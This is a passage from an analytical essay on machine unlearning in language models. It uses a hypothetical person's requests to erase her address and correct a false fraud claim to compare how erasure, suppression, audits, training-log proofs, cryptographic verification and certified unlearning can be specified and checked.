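Now let $Q$ be the mix of questions and tasks involving Ana that people bring to the model, and $e_q$ the chance that the model gets $q$ wrong because of the false claim. For some small tolerance $\tau$, correction requires

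$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}[e_q]\le\tau$$

The company can estimate the average error rate on $Q$, within a known margin, by testing a few thousand randomly drawn questions. Erasure is harder to verify because it depends on how well the best possible recovery method works. If 50 methods fail, the next one may still succeed, and the 50 failures don't limit how well it could work. A tester can therefore refute a claim of erasure with one successful method but can't prove it with any finite number of failures.

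A single correct address may only be a lucky guess, but once a method for extracting the address reliably beats guessing, anyone who reads about it can use it. A wrong answer about the conviction misleads one user, so a correction that fails once in 1,000 answers may still be worth having. Ana's specification is stricter and allows no repetition of the accusation in 3,000 answers.

A user who orders a corrected model to call Ana a fraudster learns nothing about her from the result, unlike a user who extracts her address, so the possibility of forcing the model to repeat the accusation does not make correction a worst-case problem. The more serious problem with the average is that someone has to choose $Q$. If the company samples only direct questions, it gets a precise error rate for those questions but no information about treasurer rankings.

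### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" both for removing the effect of particular training data and for suppressing certain outputs, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a filter that blocks Ana's address from a model's outputs leaves the address in the weights.

Removing material from a model's training data does not guarantee that the model won't reproduce it. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the training data included photographs that people had taken at places such as Disney World and shared under those licences.

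They note that a model could generate a person's phone number even after retraining without every document that contained it. But any model that can write digits could do the same, and a stranger would have no reason to believe the number was correct. Their health example is much stronger. A user tells the model someone's address and a few other facts, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people. Deleting all of that person's own data would not prevent this. Bogen and colleagues add that a wrong inference can also violate someone's privacy.

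One reply is that suppression is often enough. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to hide certain results from people in the EU who searched for a person's name, without necessarily deleting the information from its storage. Bogen and colleagues accept the comparison with search engines and think that suppression is often what people want. The comparison works only while the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

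*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives a different reason for judging outputs. Outsiders can't verify that a model matches a retrained one, because a company that can choose new random settings for each check could in principle produce matching outputs without deleting anything. The paper therefore proposes a criterion that depends only on outputs an auditor can observe. This criterion is easier to check but guarantees less, because a model could meet it with Ana's address still in the weights. The weaker guarantee is enough for her fraud claim, since she asked for a change in the outputs.

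Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, such as deleting the data it could find and suppressing related outputs. Both steps make sense for Ana's address, but correcting the conviction means adding a fact, which neither step does.

### Is personal data easy to specify and hard to verify?

Many cases don't fit the pattern in which personal data is easy to specify but hard to verify and false claims are the reverse, though Ana's address fits it fairly well.

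It is harder to specify what to erase when the data concern a public figure. The address of a prime minister's official residence is public knowledge, and a model should keep it. The address of the prime minister's own flat is normally private, but it may become news if a party donor paid for the flat. Deciding whether to erase it then requires a judgement about freedom of expression, and the address may appear in thousands of articles.

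Shared names make unlearning harder to specify and to measure. A specification for Ana Verel, the accountant, has to distinguish her from the cellist of the same name, although the model may have merged the two. If the model then gives the cellist's address for "Ana Verel", a test for the accountant's address records no leak, even though the model has disclosed where the cellist lives.

For some false claims, the correct answer is easy to specify and the model's answer is easy to check. The public figure in noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT wanted it to stop giving the wrong date of birth. A birth certificate establishes the right date, and a tester can check the model's answer in seconds. Both tasks are hard when the facts are disputed. If historians disagree about who ordered a killing, the company has no agreed answer to specify, so the tester has nothing to compare the model's answers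 with.

Ana's conviction is the clearest counterexample to the summary. Her request takes one sentence to state and an official extract settles it, but the effect on a treasurer ranking is among the hardest things to verify in either of her requests. Erasure of a randomly assigned identity number is easier to verify than erasure of her address, because the tester can calculate exactly how often the number would rank highly by chance. However, a good result wouldn't prove that nobody could recover the number.

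The summary's claim that erasure is hard to verify holds up best. Otherwise, the difficulty depends less on whether a statement is private or false than on two practical matters. A request is easy to specify if someone has already settled what is true and whom the statement concerns, and easy to verify if it covers answers to questions the tester can list.

### What Ana, an auditor and the company can check

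*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes three parties: the person who requests the deletion, the company that carries it out, and an auditor who checks the result. The requester can sometimes also be the auditor.

If Ana asks the chatbot for her address and it answers correctly, she knows the erasure has failed. If it doesn't give the address, she can't tell whether the company has removed it or is filtering it out of the answers. She can judge the correction much better, because she knows the truth and can read what the chatbot says about her. She can also try a few tasks, such as the treasurer ranking, but she can't see what the model writes about her for other people.

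An outside auditor can do more, depending on access. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show how a standard test can mislead an auditor who has only the released model. They fine-tuned two small language models on sets of 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. They then ran a membership test on the retrained models, comparing the 200 omitted texts with others never used in fine-tuning. Because neither group had been used to fine-tune the retrained models, the AUC should have been close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. For scientific abstracts it was 0.47 with both models, but for passages from books it was 0.12 and 0.26.

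The comparison passages came from a different group of books, and the test had partly detected that difference. After the researchers replaced them with unused passages from the same source as the 200, the AUC for one model rose from 0.26 to 0.52. An auditor without the retrained models could have accused an honest company of failing to delete data it had left out completely.

A membership score near 0.5, or chance, can be just as misleading. On the abstracts, gradient ascent with a retain term brought the average score into the acceptable range in four of seven settings, but in all four the model became far worse at predicting the texts it was meant to keep. Gulati and Wunder required a membership score near chance, a change concentrated on the forgotten texts, and little loss of general ability. No configuration they tried of three unlearning methods met all three requirements. The models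 were small and had learned the texts in fine-tuning, and the researchers caution that other settings might do better. Nobody could run this check on data from an unknown pretraining set.

An auditor who also has the model from before the unlearning can measure how much the loss on each text changed. After exact retraining, this separated deleted from retained texts almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. But deleted texts are rare, so many of those that the test flags may be false alarms. If $\pi$ is the fraction of texts that the company deleted, $t$ the share of these that the test flags and $f$ the share of other texts that it flags, then the fraction of flags that are correct is

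$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If the test flags 98% of deleted texts and 1% of retained ones, and there are 100 retained texts for each deleted one, only about half the flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder projected a precision of 37% to 79% for their two best tests at this ratio. They also found that a routine update on new data, which deleted nothing, changed the loss on the 200 abstracts 13% as much as retraining did. A change between two versions is therefore not enough to show that anything was deleted.

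Ana's company publishes its weights, so anyone can get the versions from before and after the update. A stranger with a list of Corvane addresses could look for the one that became much less probable. The old version already contains the address, but the comparison might make it easier to find.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want companies to use this kind of comparison as evidence for the person who made the request. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a question $x$, they calculate

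$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here, an unlearning method counts as auditable if $G$ separates the requested data from the retained data. On TOFU, none of 11 methods was auditable while also doing well at all three other goals of forgetting, retaining other knowledge and hiding that unlearning had taken place.

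Their remedy first trains models that lack a clear gap until $G$ reaches about 6 for the forget set, which makes each token of the old answer about 400 times less probable on average. The original model then drafts every reply, and the system rejects drafts with a high $G$. This scores well on forgetting and auditability, but the company is still running the original model behind a filter, and that model's weights still contain Ana's address. The company also calculates $G$ itself, so Ana has to trust its figures.

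Only the company can search the training data, inspect the training log and, if it can afford to, retrain. It can also build a matched control to test whether the false conviction still affects decisions. But the company has the strongest motive to find that everything worked, since another attempt costs money and may make the model worse.

### What a proof of unlearning can certify

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why a company's published log of a training run without Ana's newsletter may prove nothing to outsiders. Training computes each update from the average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest company could replace every batch in the log that contained the newsletter with another that produces nearly the same update. The forged log would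 then appear to show that the old weights were produced without the newsletter. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only offer for audit the claim that it ran a particular algorithm.

Ana might reasonably not care how the weights were produced. She wants to know whether someone can extract her address from them, and a tester can test for this by attacking the weights, without any log. The result mainly means that she should not accept a log in place of such a test.

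Cryptography can make claims about the algorithm much harder to fake. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the company gives the user a short proof that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and another that the deleted record is not in the new training set. The user can check both without repeating the training. However, each record needs a unique identifier, and the system does not detect a company that adds the same text again under a new identifier. The paper demonstrates the system on regression models and simple neural networks.

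*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder to forge batches by requiring the company to choose them with randomness that others can verify. This doesn't help if a near-copy of the deleted record remains in the data, because the copy produces almost the same updates. The method can only flag such copies as suspicious. If the company deletes Ana's newsletter but misses a blog post with the same address, it can still give her a valid proof about the newsletter.

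These proofs also take an enormous amount of computing. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining and instead prove a simpler operation, which sets selected weights to zero and adjusts others to compensate. The proof took about two hours for an image classifier. They estimate that this is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining, which would therefore take over 2,000 years. The proof establishes only that the prescribed change was made to the weights, so they tested by experiment whether the change made the model forget.

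Certified unlearning gives a mathematical guarantee about the result, usually a proven limit on how much the unlearned model can differ statistically from a retrained one, as *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) describes. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that an outsider can check such a guarantee with little computation, by confirming that the loss is close to its minimum and that the company added the right amount of random noise.

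Deep networks don't have such a simple loss. *WARP* (2025) adds that the guarantees it examined also require the company to have trained the original model with the same kind of noise, which developers of existing language models have generally not done. Some newer methods don't need the assumption about the loss, including the one in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which also tries to reduce the drop in accuracy that such noise usually causes. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all methods with guarantees of this general kind for models that classify or predict, not ones that generate text.

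Even a certified language model could disclose Ana's address. Suppose the company retrained many times without the newsletter, and half of the resulting models gave her address because of the blog post. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the certified procedure would produce a model that gives the address with a probability between about 45% and 55%. The guarantee would still hold because it limits only the newsletter's influence, whether or not the model discloses the address.

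A certificate would be even less useful for the claim about the fraud conviction. The company could prove that its training data contains no record of a conviction, but that was already true when the model first generated the claim, so Ana would learn more by asking the chatbot.
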